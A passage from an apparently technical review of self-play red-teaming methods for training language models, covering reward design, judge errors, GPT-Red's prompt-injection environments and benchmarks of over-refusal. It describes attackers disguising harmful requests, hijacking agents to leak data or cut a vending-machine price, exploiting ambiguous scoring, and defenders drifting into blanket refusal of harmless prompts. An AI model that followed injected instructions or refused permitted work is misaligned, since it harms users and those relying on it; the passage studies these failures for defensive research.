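The problem gets worse when the judge misidentifies refusals. If it misses 10% of refusals and mistakes 10% of answers for refusals, the effect of the refusal term shrinks by a fifth, and the threshold in the 40% case falls to 37.5%.

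How often a real judge makes such mistakes depends on the prompts. Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B Qwen model with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, and its compliance on XSTest was 94.9%, compared with 96.0% with WildGuard. The difference is small, but two judges can make the same mistakes, and XSTest's plainly worded prompts are less likely to confuse a judge than an attacker's rewrites.

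A larger refusal term raises the threshold towards one half but never past it. If the judge labels most of a group of prompts harmful, no choice of reward sizes will make answering them earn more than refusing them.

Raising $r_{\text{refusal}}$ also reduces safety. Suppose an attacker disguises a harmful request so that the judge labels the prompt harmful only 20% of the time, but labels 90% of the answers harmful. By the same formula, the threshold is 5% when the rewards are equal in size. Since 20% is above that, the defender should refuse. If the developer doubles $r_{\text{refusal}}$, the threshold rises to 27.5%, which is above 20%, so the defender earns more by complying.

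A developer could take the prompt's label from the seed instead of from the judge. This would protect harmless prompts from mislabelling as long as the attacker hasn't changed their intent. But the faithfulness reward relies on the judge to check whether the intent has changed.

### The attacker gains by finding the judge's mistakes

Judge errors on one prompt also affect prompts that the judge always labels correctly. On a borderline prompt with $p = 0.4$ and $h = 0.2$, the defender earns 0.8 whether it refuses or answers, whereas it can earn 2 on H or B. An attacker that can send any prompt will therefore send only the borderline prompt, and the value of the game falls from 2 to 0.8.

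An equilibrium defender now needs to score only 0.8 on every other prompt. On B, that allows it to refuse 60% of the time, since $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. On H, it can comply 30% of the time:

$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-2) = 0.8.$$

One unreliable label has weakened both the requirement to help and the requirement to be safe. The unchanged seeds in Self-RedTeam help counter this because the defender still receives plain versions of H and B and loses reward whenever it handles them badly. That protection is lost if the designer lets the attacker choose every prompt.

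Wallace and colleagues found that their trained attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases in which the scoring code counted a reasonable reply as a failure. This happened even though the code checked definite rules, such as whether a reply contained a forbidden symbol, so replacing a model judge with a program doesn't remove the problem.

### Safety Self-Play has no harmless prompts

Safety Self-Play, a method released in January 2026, shows what happens to the game when a designer leaves both of Self-RedTeam's measures out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, have one model play both roles and train it on 5,000 harmful goals. A judge rates each response from 1 to 5, where 1 means a refusal or a safe redirection and 5 means that the model fully carried out the forbidden request. The rewards are

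$$r_D = \frac{5 - \text{rating}}{4}, \qquad r_A = \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{4}.$$

The two players' rewards always add up to 1, which makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum game. Wang and colleagues value this coupling because it prevents a degenerate outcome in which both players' rewards rise together. But it doesn't prevent blanket refusal, because a defender that refuses everything earns the maximum reward of 1 in every exchange, so refusing is a best response to every attacker.

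Requiring subgame perfection wouldn't rule out blanket refusal either, because a safe answer to a harmless question can at best match the rating of a refusal.

Little else in the method protects helpfulness. The judge rates a safe redirection as highly as a refusal, so the defender neither gains nor loses reward by offering something useful instead of refusing. The training objective has no term for helpfulness and no penalty for drifting from the original model.

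Wang and colleagues add a memory of failures, which stores harmful goals on which the attacker did badly and attack prompts on which the defender did badly. Later training most often reuses the entries with the lowest rewards and those it has rarely replayed. Because refusing a harmless question never counts as a failure, this memory shifts training even further towards harmful prompts.

The success rates of six attack methods against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 38.6–94.5% to 1.3–3.0%. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, they fell to 2.6–8.8%. An always-refuse defender would score 0% on all of these tests, so these rates don't measure whether the model still answers harmless questions.

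This doesn't mean that the trained model refuses everything. It starts as an ordinary assistant, and the reward doesn't directly push it to refuse harmless prompts. How often it refuses them depends on how far learning to refuse one kind of prompt spreads to others. The defender that Wen and colleagues trained only on plain prompts refused about half of the harmless lookalikes, which is reason for concern.

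### GPT-Red's defenders have a task to finish

OpenAI's GPT-Red starts from a different kind of exchange. Most of its training concerns prompt injection, where the user's own request is usually legitimate. Wallace and colleagues built the training environments mainly by converting ordinary tasks in browsing, email, coding and other tool use. A round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender from the population, a place for the attack (such as one tool result or one file) and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
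2. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. An invalid attack earns 0.
4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
5. The system scores the attacker on whether it achieved its goal, scores the defender on whether it resisted and completed the original task, and updates both.

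In the terms of the abstract game, the set of malicious prompts is empty here. Every exchange contains a legitimate request, so a defender that refuses everything always misses a reward it could have earned. This holds only if the task remains possible. For example, when the attacker replaces an image the defender needs, Wallace and colleagues require the new image to preserve the facts necessary for the task.

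The game GPT-Red plays is also not zero-sum, because both attacker and defender fail if the defender spots the attack but abandons the user's task. Self-RedTeam rewards its attacker for such a refusal, so the attacker searches for harmless prompts that cause one. GPT-Red gains nothing from a refusal unless its goal is to stop the task, so only the defender's own reward pushes the defender to stay useful.

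The way the two parts of that reward are combined affects when a defender should stop if it is unsure it can resist an attack. Suppose it expects that, if it carries on, the attack will hijack it with probability $g$ and it will otherwise finish the task. If it earns 1 only for both resisting and finishing, carrying on earns $1-g$ on average and stopping earns 0, so it should carry on even at $g = 0.9$. If it earns half a point for resisting and half for finishing, stopping earns 0.5, so it should stop when $g$ is above 0.5. A designer who wants the model to stop in dangerous situations therefore has to give some reward for stopping safely. Wallace and colleagues describe the desired behaviour as ignoring the malicious instructions and solving the task, but give no formula for partial success.

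Two other groups of environments penalize blanket refusal less consistently. In direct prompt injection, a user's message conflicts with higher-priority instructions from the developer or the system. The tasks include never revealing a PIN and converting text into a fixed structure. A defender that refuses everything keeps the PIN secret but fails to convert the text, so whether blanket refusal loses overall depends on the mix of tasks.

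GPT-Red's direct-injection tasks extend an earlier OpenAI dataset, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists over-refusal among the shortcuts that models can learn when they train on conflicting instructions. After the researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on the dataset's tasks with freshly generated attacks, its average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour on general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, while helpfulness on those tests improved. The researchers report minimal loss of other capabilities.

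The remaining environments cover ordinary jailbreaks, where the request itself is harmful. The attacker tries to bring the response as close as possible to a maximally harmful answer, and the defender tries to keep it far away by refusing or giving a safe reply. The score gives no credit for usefulness, so refusing everything would again be a best response within these environments. GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks than on text-based prompt injection, and the injection tasks in the same run still penalise a defender that stops doing its task.

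### GPT-Red's results and the missing refusal figures

GPT-Red became a strong attacker. OpenAI reports in its announcement that, when tested on scenarios and goals not included in its training, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also achieved all three of its goals against a working AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

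In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained by self-play with defenders trained against attackers that never learned. The self-play defenders improved faster and became more robust. Early runs with a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow set of attacks, so the full run used many defenders.

The main safety results are for GPT-5.6, which was trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red but wasn't a defender in the self-play run. They therefore show how training on a strong attacker's prompts can help a later model, but not which strategies the self-play players converged on.

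| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the scenarios of the human competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from that competition | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |
| Strong attacks, datasets and domains held out from training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The last row is the hardest test because Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They note that errors and ambiguities in the scoring prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap in results OpenAI added to the model's safety documentation in August. The failure rate was about 0.05% for direct attacks but higher for attacks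 that came through tools and outside content.

OpenAI writes in its announcement that it tested general capabilities, designed specific tests for over-refusal, and found that normal capabilities were unaffected. It concludes that the gains came from resisting malicious instructions rather than refusing legitimate requests. Wallace and colleagues' paper also lists over-refusal among the things its evaluations measure, but neither document gives a refusal rate or a before-and-after score for completed tasks. The reward design makes OpenAI's conclusion plausible for prompt injection. For jailbreaks, where a useful answer earns no reward, an outside reader has only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.6 doesn't refuse more than it should.

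## Deciding whether one model should play both roles

GPT-Red attacks separate defender models, whereas in Self-RedTeam one model attacks itself. This choice affects how to interpret a low attack success rate, because a weak attacker can make a defender look unbeatable.

Suppose a defender would give harmful answers to 20% of well-disguised requests, but its attacker disguises its requests well only half the time. The measured success rate is then 10%. If the attacker gets worse and manages this only 10% of the time, the rate drops to 2%, although the defender hasn't changed. The pair may also be far from equilibrium, since a better attacker could still succeed much more often.

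### How Self-RedTeam fits two roles into one model

Liu and colleagues use the same parameters for both roles, so the roles differ only in the text the model receives. The attacker gets a system prompt that describes it as a red-teaming assistant, a seed to rewrite, and a list of conditions for winning. The defender gets the model's default system prompt and the attacker's finished prompt. Each training update combines examples from both roles.

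Before Liu and colleagues divide each role's learning signal by its standard deviation, they subtract that role's average:

$$\text{signal}_P^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{signal}_P - \text{mean}_P}{\text{std}_P}, \qquad P = \text{attacker or defender}.$$

Suppose ten attacks use harmful prompts and one succeeds. With both reward sizes at 1, the attacker gets −2 nine times and +2 once, and the defender gets the opposite. If training normalised both roles' rewards together, the attacker would get a signal of −1 for each failed attack and +1 for the successful one. If it normalised each role's rewards separately, those signals would be about −0.33 and +3, so the attacker would learn much more from its rare success. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

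They prefer a single model partly because it saves GPU memory. Two full models would double the memory requirement or force the developer to keep moving parameters on and off the GPUs. Self-play with one model needs no more GPU memory than training a defender on fixed prompts, although it took 44–48% longer in their tests. They also want the model to find and correct its own blind spots instead of overfitting to an outside attacker.

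### The self-consistency argument

La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing parameters weakens the attacker. Let $\theta$ be the shared parameters. The defender's objective $J_D(\theta)$ is its average reward when the model plays both roles, and the attacker's objective $J_A(\theta)$ is the average of the negative reward. A *gradient*, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. In their first equation, the combined update is

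$$\nabla_\theta J_D + \nabla_\theta J_A = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big)\Big]. \tag{1}$$

The first term in the inner brackets changes how likely the model is to give the response $y$, and the other changes how likely it is to write the attack $x$. La Malfa and colleagues consider two cases:

- If the defender resists and $r > 0$, the update makes the response more likely and the attack less likely. They argue that the model learns to avoid attacks it can already handle instead of finding stronger ones.
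- If the attack succeeds and $r < 0$, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful response less likely. Both changes act on the same parameters, so they "collide" and the model settles in a "stagnant middle ground".

Their second equation describes what a small defender update, with learning rate $\eta$, does to the attacker:

$$J_A(\theta^+) = J_A(\theta) + \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta J_A, \nabla_\theta J_D \rangle + O(\eta^2). \tag{2}$$

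The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly similar directions and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. La Malfa and colleagues warn that when the gradients align, improving the defender also improves the attacker's objective.

### Testing the argument

As the paper defines the objectives, this alignment is impossible. The attacker's objective is exactly the negative of the defender's, $J_A(\theta) = -J_D(\theta)$, for every $\theta$. Their full gradients therefore add up to zero, and the inner product in equation 2 is

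$$\langle \nabla_\theta J_A, \nabla_\theta J_D \rangle = -\|\nabla_\theta J_D\|^2,$$

which is never positive. Equation 2 then says only that what the defender gains, the attacker loses.

The right-hand side of equation 1 isn't generally zero because it is not the sum of the full gradients. The shared parameters affect both the attack and the response, so each full gradient has a term for both. Equation 1 keeps only the term for the text that each role writes itself. Training does the same, so the right-hand side describes a real update. Call its two parts

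$$g_D = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad g_A = -\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

With these role-by-role gradients, the argument can be repaired. Suppose the model takes one small step along $g_D + g_A$. To see how much each role improved, test the new defender against the old attacker and the new attacker against the old defender. Ignoring terms in $\eta^2$, the gains are

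$$\text{defender: } \eta\big(\|g_D\|^2 + \langle g_A, g_D\rangle\big), \qquad \text{attacker: } \eta\big(\|g_A\|^2 + \langle g_A, g_D\rangle\big).$$

With separate parameters, the inner product disappears from both formulas. Sharing parameters therefore slows both roles when their gradients oppose each other and helps both when their gradients align. This is the opposite of La Malfa and colleagues' warning about gradient alignment.

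The change in the average reward is the defender's gain minus the attacker's, or $\eta(\|g_D\|^2 - \|g_A\|^2)$. The inner product cancels out, so a developer who plots only the average reward could miss the interference.

Even an attacker with its own parameters learns to avoid attacks that fail and repeat attacks that work. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, and it becomes a problem only if changing the attacker's writing also makes the defender's replies worse, or changing the defender's replies makes the attacker's writing worse.

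### A middle ground that looks like an equilibrium

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose one number between −1 and 1 sets how cautious the model is. Defending works best at 1, and attacking works best at −1. If the attacker's caution is $a$ and the defender's is $d$, let the defender's average reward be

$$V = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(1+a)^2 - (1-d)^2\big].$$

Two separate models would reach $a = -1$ and $d = 1$, which is the equilibrium, with a value of 0. A shared model without role instructions must use the same number, $\theta$, for both. Its role-by-role gradients are

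$$g_D = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta), \qquad g_A = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\theta), \qquad g_D + g_A = -\theta.$$

Training therefore stops at $\theta = 0$. The average reward there is 0, the same as at equilibrium, but either role could gain 0.25 by changing its caution while the other's stayed fixed, so exploitability is 0.5.

### Can instructions keep the roles apart?

The example assumes that the model must be equally cautious in both roles. A language model can behave differently under different instructions. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seed and the instructions out of their notation "without loss of generality", but these are what let one set of parameters act as two policies:

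$$\pi_A(x) = \pi_\theta(x \mid \text{seed}, \text{attacker instructions}), \qquad \pi_D(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{defender instructions}).$$

If the model stored its behaviour for each role in completely separate parameters, $g_A$ and $g_D$ would not overlap and sharing one model would do no harm. Real networks reuse parameters across contexts, so the amount of interference has to be measured. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues report a numerical analysis in which the gradients conflict when one model learns both roles. How much a conflict slows the defender's learning depends on the size of $\langle g_A, g_D\rangle$ relative to $\|g_D\|^2$.

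Liu and colleagues provide behavioural evidence. They sampled thousands of attacks per model from checkpoints between training steps 100 and 200, and used another language model to label cases where the attacker refused to write an attack.

| Model | Attacker refusals | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.10% | 3,121 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04% | 4,691 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.11% | 4,698 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.27% | 4,527 |
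| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, safety training removed | 7.21% | 4,705 |

The Qwen models kept the two roles well separated when handling harmful prompts. As defenders, the trained models responded safely to about 97% or more of the toxic prompts in the OR-Bench test, and as attackers they almost never refused to write a harmful prompt.

In the ordinary Llama model, the defender's caution carried over to the attacker role. One checkpoint refused requests to rewrite questions, including a harmless one about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, while another checkpoint from the same stage of training completed the same requests. The refusing checkpoint was also somewhat harder to jailbreak and refused more harmless prompts as a defender.

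Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's existing tendency to over-refuse, and interpret the drop from 25.27% to 7.21% as a sign that self-play partly corrects it. But the 7.21% comes from a different starting model, from which most of the refusals had already been removed. That model's rate of safe responses to OR-Bench's toxic prompts rose from 1.4% before self-play to 84.6% afterwards. Its refusals as an attacker may therefore be behavior it learned as a defender. Confirming this would require the attacker's refusal rate before training.

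When the attacker refuses to write an attack, the attempt is wasted, and the defender can easily respond safely. If the attacker refuses a quarter of the time and 20% of its other attempts succeed, the measured attack success rate is 15%. Liu and colleagues reply that the attacker exists only to improve the defender, and their Llama defenders did become safer on most tests. A more willing attacker might still have improved them further.

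### One frozen model with two adapters

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which gives each role its own parameters without needing two full models. They freeze the original model and train a small adapter for each role using low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

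$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain 128,000 numbers, and training changes only these. The attacker and defender each have their own $B$ and $A$, and the system loads the adapter for whichever role is playing.

La Malfa and colleagues kept Self-RedTeam's role instructions, seeds and judge, set the defender's learning rate to three times the attacker's, and trained for 100 to 200 steps. On Qwen2.5-14B, the adapters added about 250 million parameters, or 2% of the model, and training took five hours on three GPUs. The extra memory that worried Liu and colleagues is therefore small. Both roles start from the same model, so this design can still expose the model's own blind spots.

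In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues prove that if the objective is smooth, a small enough gradient step improves the defender against the current attacker. They also prove that the attacker's update doesn't change the defender's parameters. The attacker still affects what the defender learns, because it chooses the prompts. They point out that these results don't guarantee safety or convergence to an equilibrium. Separate adapters don't change the rewards, so if always refusing was an equilibrium policy without them, it still is.

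### Are the separate attackers stronger?

La Malfa and colleagues compared attackers by giving each one 100 prompts from a dataset of harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether the defender's response gave substantive harmful help. Each attacker faced the original Qwen model and then, in a cross-play test, the defender trained by the other method.

| Attacker | Defender | Success, 3B models | Success, 7B models |
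|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Anchored | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | Anchored | 6% | 6% |

The samples are small. If we treat the results as independent, the 17-point gap against the original 3B model has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 29 points. For 7B, the gap is 15 points and the interval is 5 to 25. In cross-play, the gaps of 11 and 12 points have intervals of about 2 to 20 and 3 to 21. The anchored attackers are probably stronger, but it is uncertain by how much. These intervals also don't include variation between training runs.

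La Malfa and colleagues also conclude from cross-play that Self-RedTeam's defender is markedly more permissive, but the two matches have different attackers as well as different defenders. At 3B, the anchored attacker's success rate is 35% against the original model and 17% against Self-RedTeam's defender, a reduction of about half. The anchored defender reduces the success of Self-RedTeam's attacker by two thirds. At 7B, the reductions are a quarter and a third, respectively. With 100 prompts, the differences between these reductions are too small to rank the defenders, and most of the cross-play gap could come from the attackers alone.

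It is also unclear why Self-RedTeam's attackers did worse. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to review the attacks. According to the review, Self-RedTeam's 3B attacker often wrote advice about improving the prompt instead of an attack. At 7B, the attacks were coherent but short and thinly disguised, averaging 90 tokens compared with 251 for the anchored attacker.

Conflicting gradients could cause such failures, but so could damage from retraining every parameter of a small model. The 3B Self-RedTeam model scored 50.3% on a commonsense test, compared with 69.9% for the original model and 70.0% for the anchored one. MAGIC uses separate models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separating them either, because it also uses different rewards and prepares its attacker before self-play. A cleaner experiment would compare one shared adapter with two separate adapters and keep everything else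 the same.

### The benefit for defenders varies with model size

La Malfa and colleagues also tested the defenders on standard jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | WildGuardTest | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% |
| 3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7B | WildGuardTest | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
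| 14B | WildGuardTest | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The anchored defender is clearly safer at 3B, but at 14B Self-RedTeam does better on both tests. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep the roles apart without separate parameters. Full retraining may also do less damage to a larger model.

La Malfa and colleagues' figures for Self-RedTeam are much worse than those Liu and colleagues report for their own models. On WildJailbreak, for example, Liu and colleagues measured attack success of 53.9% at 3B and 48.9% at 7B. The two teams' figures for the original models are closer, at 94.9% and 86.6% for 3B. The trained checkpoints or the way La Malfa and colleagues ran them may have put Self-RedTeam at a disadvantage, which could also have affected the attacker tests.

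Adapters also have a reliability problem. One 7B run with rank 32 looked healthy at step 50, with an attack success rate of 21.7% on WildGuardTest. By step 100 it had collapsed, and the rate was 80.7% on WildGuardTest and 100% on WildJailbreak. La Malfa and colleagues report that a collapsed model typically produces a string of exclamation marks. That output doesn't help an attacker, so if this run failed the same way, its high "attack success" probably reflects the judge misclassifying nonsense.

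Before these results, Liu and colleagues had argued that LoRA-based safety methods are brittle, citing two other methods that depend heavily on which layers the developer adapts. They moved Self-RedTeam from Llama to Qwen without changing its main training settings. The adapter runs in *Reflections and Fragments* used different layers and training schedules for different model families.

### Testing each role against a fixed opponent

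To separate a strong defender from a weak attacker, La Malfa and colleagues recommend four matches in *Reflections and Fragments*:

| | Original defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | Baseline | Shows whether the defender improved |
| Trained attacker | Shows whether the attacker improved | Tests both against a stronger opponent |

They used this approach with separate adapters and attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. On 100 harmful seeds held out from training, the original Qwen3.6 attacker succeeded 17% of the time against the original defender. The trained attacker raised this to 29%, and the trained defender lowered it to 7.7%, so both roles improved. On WildJailbreak, the trained defender cut attack success from 15.4% to 7.3%, but the trained attacker raised it only to 17.8%. The attacker's increase was not statistically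 significant at any of the three checkpoints. The experiment had no shared-parameter version, so it doesn't show that using separate adapters caused the improvements.

Their training judge also has a separate label, "defanged", for attempts that never posed a real threat. The two roles' final rewards add up to −1 for these attempts and −0.3 when the defender refuses a genuine attack, so the game is no longer exactly zero-sum. But the training signal now distinguishes attempts that failed because the attack was harmless from those the defender successfully resisted.

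Separate parameters don't guarantee a varied attacker, as GPT-Red's early runs with a single defender showed. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also gives the attacker and defender separate adapters, and alternates between training each one every 10 steps. It uses the defender from the point where the attacker's reward levels off, because further training risks fitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies.

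A reward that has leveled off doesn't show that the pair has reached an equilibrium, so a developer still needs to train a new attacker against the final defender. The new attacker should have separate parameters and a different starting point. Testing it against the original model also helps, because a weak attacker's failure against the trained defender means little.

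## Testing whether the trained defender is useful

A defender that refuses everything also refuses a new attacker's harmful requests, so even a very strong attacker can't reveal that it always refuses. A developer therefore needs tests that such a defender fails, and can quickly check a set of tests by working out what an always-refuse model would score on it.

### What an always-refuse model would score

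Liu and colleagues evaluate Self-RedTeam on 11 safety measures. Nine use harmful prompts, including plain requests, jailbreaks and "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules. The other two measure compliance with harmless prompts, one using XSTest and the other using WildJailbreak prompts that only look harmful.

Suppose every measure runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best score. An always-refuse model scores 1 on the nine harmful measures and 0 on the two harmless ones, so its average is 9/11, or about 0.82. The table shows real models' averages on the same eleven measures, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results.

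| Model | Original | After Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The always-refuse model would beat three of the four original models. All the trained models beat it, but the 3B model does so by only 0.04.

Liu and colleagues summarise the 14B results with a different average. They average the percentage improvements over the original model on 11 measures, which gives 36.43%. An always-refuse model would score 38.8% by the same formula. It would improve by 100% on the six measures of attack success and by between 3% and 12% on the three measures of safe responses, and get 100% worse on the two measures of compliance. Liu and colleagues also report each measure separately, and those results show that their model's average doesn't come from refusing everything.

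The next table averages the harmful and harmless measures separately for several versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which makes the problem easier to see. In one version, the players wrote no hidden reasoning before their prompts and responses. Another comes from latent adversarial training, which uses no self-play and instead trains a model to respond safely even when its internal activations are disturbed.

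| Version of Llama | All 11 measures | Nine harmful | Two harmless | Both groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses (hypothetical) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Original | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Self-RedTeam | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The version without hidden reasoning has the highest average across all 11 measures, although it refuses nearly half of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When attack prevention and benign compliance have equal weight, it scores slightly below the original model. Equal weighting is still a choice about how many refusals of harmless requests to accept for each prevented attack, so a developer should report attack success and benign compliance side by side.

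### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Ordinary questions rarely reveal over-refusal, because even a cautious model answers a request for a pancake recipe. Both tests of over-refusal therefore use harmless prompts that a careless model might mistake for attacks. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts are short and written by hand. One might ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. WildJailbreak's lookalikes are elaborate like jailbreaks but ask for something innocent.

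XSTest also includes 200 harmful prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, short for "over-refusal benchmark", similarly includes 600 toxic prompts. Self-RedTeam's 11 measures use only the toxic prompts from OR-Bench, so a high OR-Bench score there means that the model often refused them. Readers would also need the model's results on OR-Bench's harmless prompts to judge over-refusal.

After Self-RedTeam training, the three Qwen models still answered 96.6% (3B), 97.9% (7B) and 96.9% (14B) of WildJailbreak's lookalikes, compared with 99.2% before. On XSTest, the trained models answered 89.0%, 96.0% and 96.3%. Llama's compliance with the lookalikes fell from 98.4% to 93.6%.

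Training against a learning attacker seems to cause a small part of this over-refusal. Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on fixed attacks, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Compared with fixed attacks, self-play lowered the four models' compliance with the lookalikes by 0.5 to 1.9 points, and lowered attack success on WildJailbreak by 4.5 to 13.3 points. The trade-off was worse for the Llama model whose safety training had been removed. Self-play lowered attack success against it by 19.2 points, but also lowered its compliance by 8.8 points.

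The two harmless tests can give opposite verdicts on the same model:

| Version | XSTest compliance | Lookalike compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 92.4% | 98.4% |
| Llama, self-play without hidden reasoning | 98.5% | 52.8% |
| Llama, latent adversarial training | 0.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 94.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, latent adversarial training | 55.2% | 88.4% |

After latent adversarial training, Llama answered only one of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts but more than four fifths of the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The model trained by self-play without hidden reasoning did the opposite, answering far more of XSTest than of the jailbreak lookalikes. Perhaps the first model learned to react to alarming words and the second to the elaborate style of a jailbreak, but the scores alone can't confirm this. A developer who ran only XSTest would have judged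 the self-play model better than the original.

Hidden reasoning alone restored Llama's compliance with the lookalikes from 52.8% to 85.2%. With extra training on ordinary conversations as well, compliance reached 93.6%. Liu and colleagues credit the whole recovery to hidden reasoning, although the last part came only with the extra training. On Qwen2.5-14B, hidden reasoning made little difference, with compliance at 94.8% without it and 95.5% with it.

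### Why two teams disagree about the same models

Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam raised XSTest compliance on all three Qwen models. La Malfa and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with their own method, which trains a separate adapter for each role, and found that Self-RedTeam lowered compliance on all three.

| Model | Tests by | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
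| 3B | Liu and colleagues | 87.2% | 89.0% | – |
| 3B | La Malfa and colleagues | 96.0% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| 7B | Liu and colleagues | 94.8% | 96.0% | – |
| 7B | La Malfa and colleagues | 91.2% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| 14B | Liu and colleagues | 95.6% | 96.3% | – |
| 14B | La Malfa and colleagues | 98.4% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

All the changes are small. At 3B, one team measured a rise of four or five prompts out of 250, and the other measured a fall of seven. The two teams' scores for the original 3B model differ by 22 prompts, although both used the same questions. How each team ran the test therefore affected the scores more than the training did.

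On the harmful half of XSTest, the original 3B model responded safely to 90% of prompts in Liu and colleagues' tests, but to only 61% in La Malfa and colleagues' tests. At every model size, the team that measured more safe responses to harmful prompts also measured more refusals of harmless ones. A difference in set-up, such as the instructions, the answer format or the way a classifier recognises refusals, probably shifted both figures in the same direction.

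Subtracting the share of harmful prompts to which the model fails to respond safely from the share of harmless prompts that it answers removes some of this shift. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that complies with everything. At 3B, Self-RedTeam raised this gap from 77.2 to 80.3 points in one team's tests and from 57.0 to 58.7 in the other's. At 14B, it rose from 84.6 to 87.8 and from 71.9 to 74.3. At 7B, the teams still disagree, with a rise from 83.8 to 87.2 and a fall from 82.7 to 81.3. On this measure, Self-RedTeam mostly made the models slightly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, even where compliance fell.

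La Malfa and colleagues also give two different XSTest scores for each size of model trained with their method. The main results list 88.4% for the 7B model and 96.8% for the 14B model, while a later breakdown by topic lists 91.5% and 98.0%. The 14B figure in the breakdown matches the score of an earlier checkpoint in the appendix. The 7B figure is harder to explain, because 91.5% of 250 prompts is not a whole number. It equals the same model's score on the 200 harmful prompts, so it may have come from the neighbouring column.

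The discrepancy affects one of the paper's conclusions. La Malfa and colleagues call Self-RedTeam a "blunt instrument" that sacrifices benign compliance, and say that their 7B model improves on the original's 91.2%. Using the figure from the main results, their model answers seven fewer prompts than the original and one fewer than Self-RedTeam. The 14B models tie. Their method leads on XSTest only at 3B, by five prompts.

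Low compliance doesn't always mean refusal. The 7B adapter run that collapsed during training answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, about as few as a model that refuses everything. But it also failed nearly every safety test, probably because it was producing nonsense. Reading a few dozen responses would be enough to tell refusals from nonsense.

### Losing usefulness without refusing

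Suppose someone asks for a three-day itinerary in Lisbon, and the model replies, "See the sights and try the food." This reply would count as full compliance under the judge's labels for harm and refusal.

AlpacaEval 2 measures some of what these labels miss. The tested model and a reference model, here GPT-4o, respond to the same ordinary instructions. A language model judges which reply is better, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. The score corrects for length because such judges tend to prefer longer answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit or a required format.

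Liu and colleagues tested several versions of Qwen2.5-14B:

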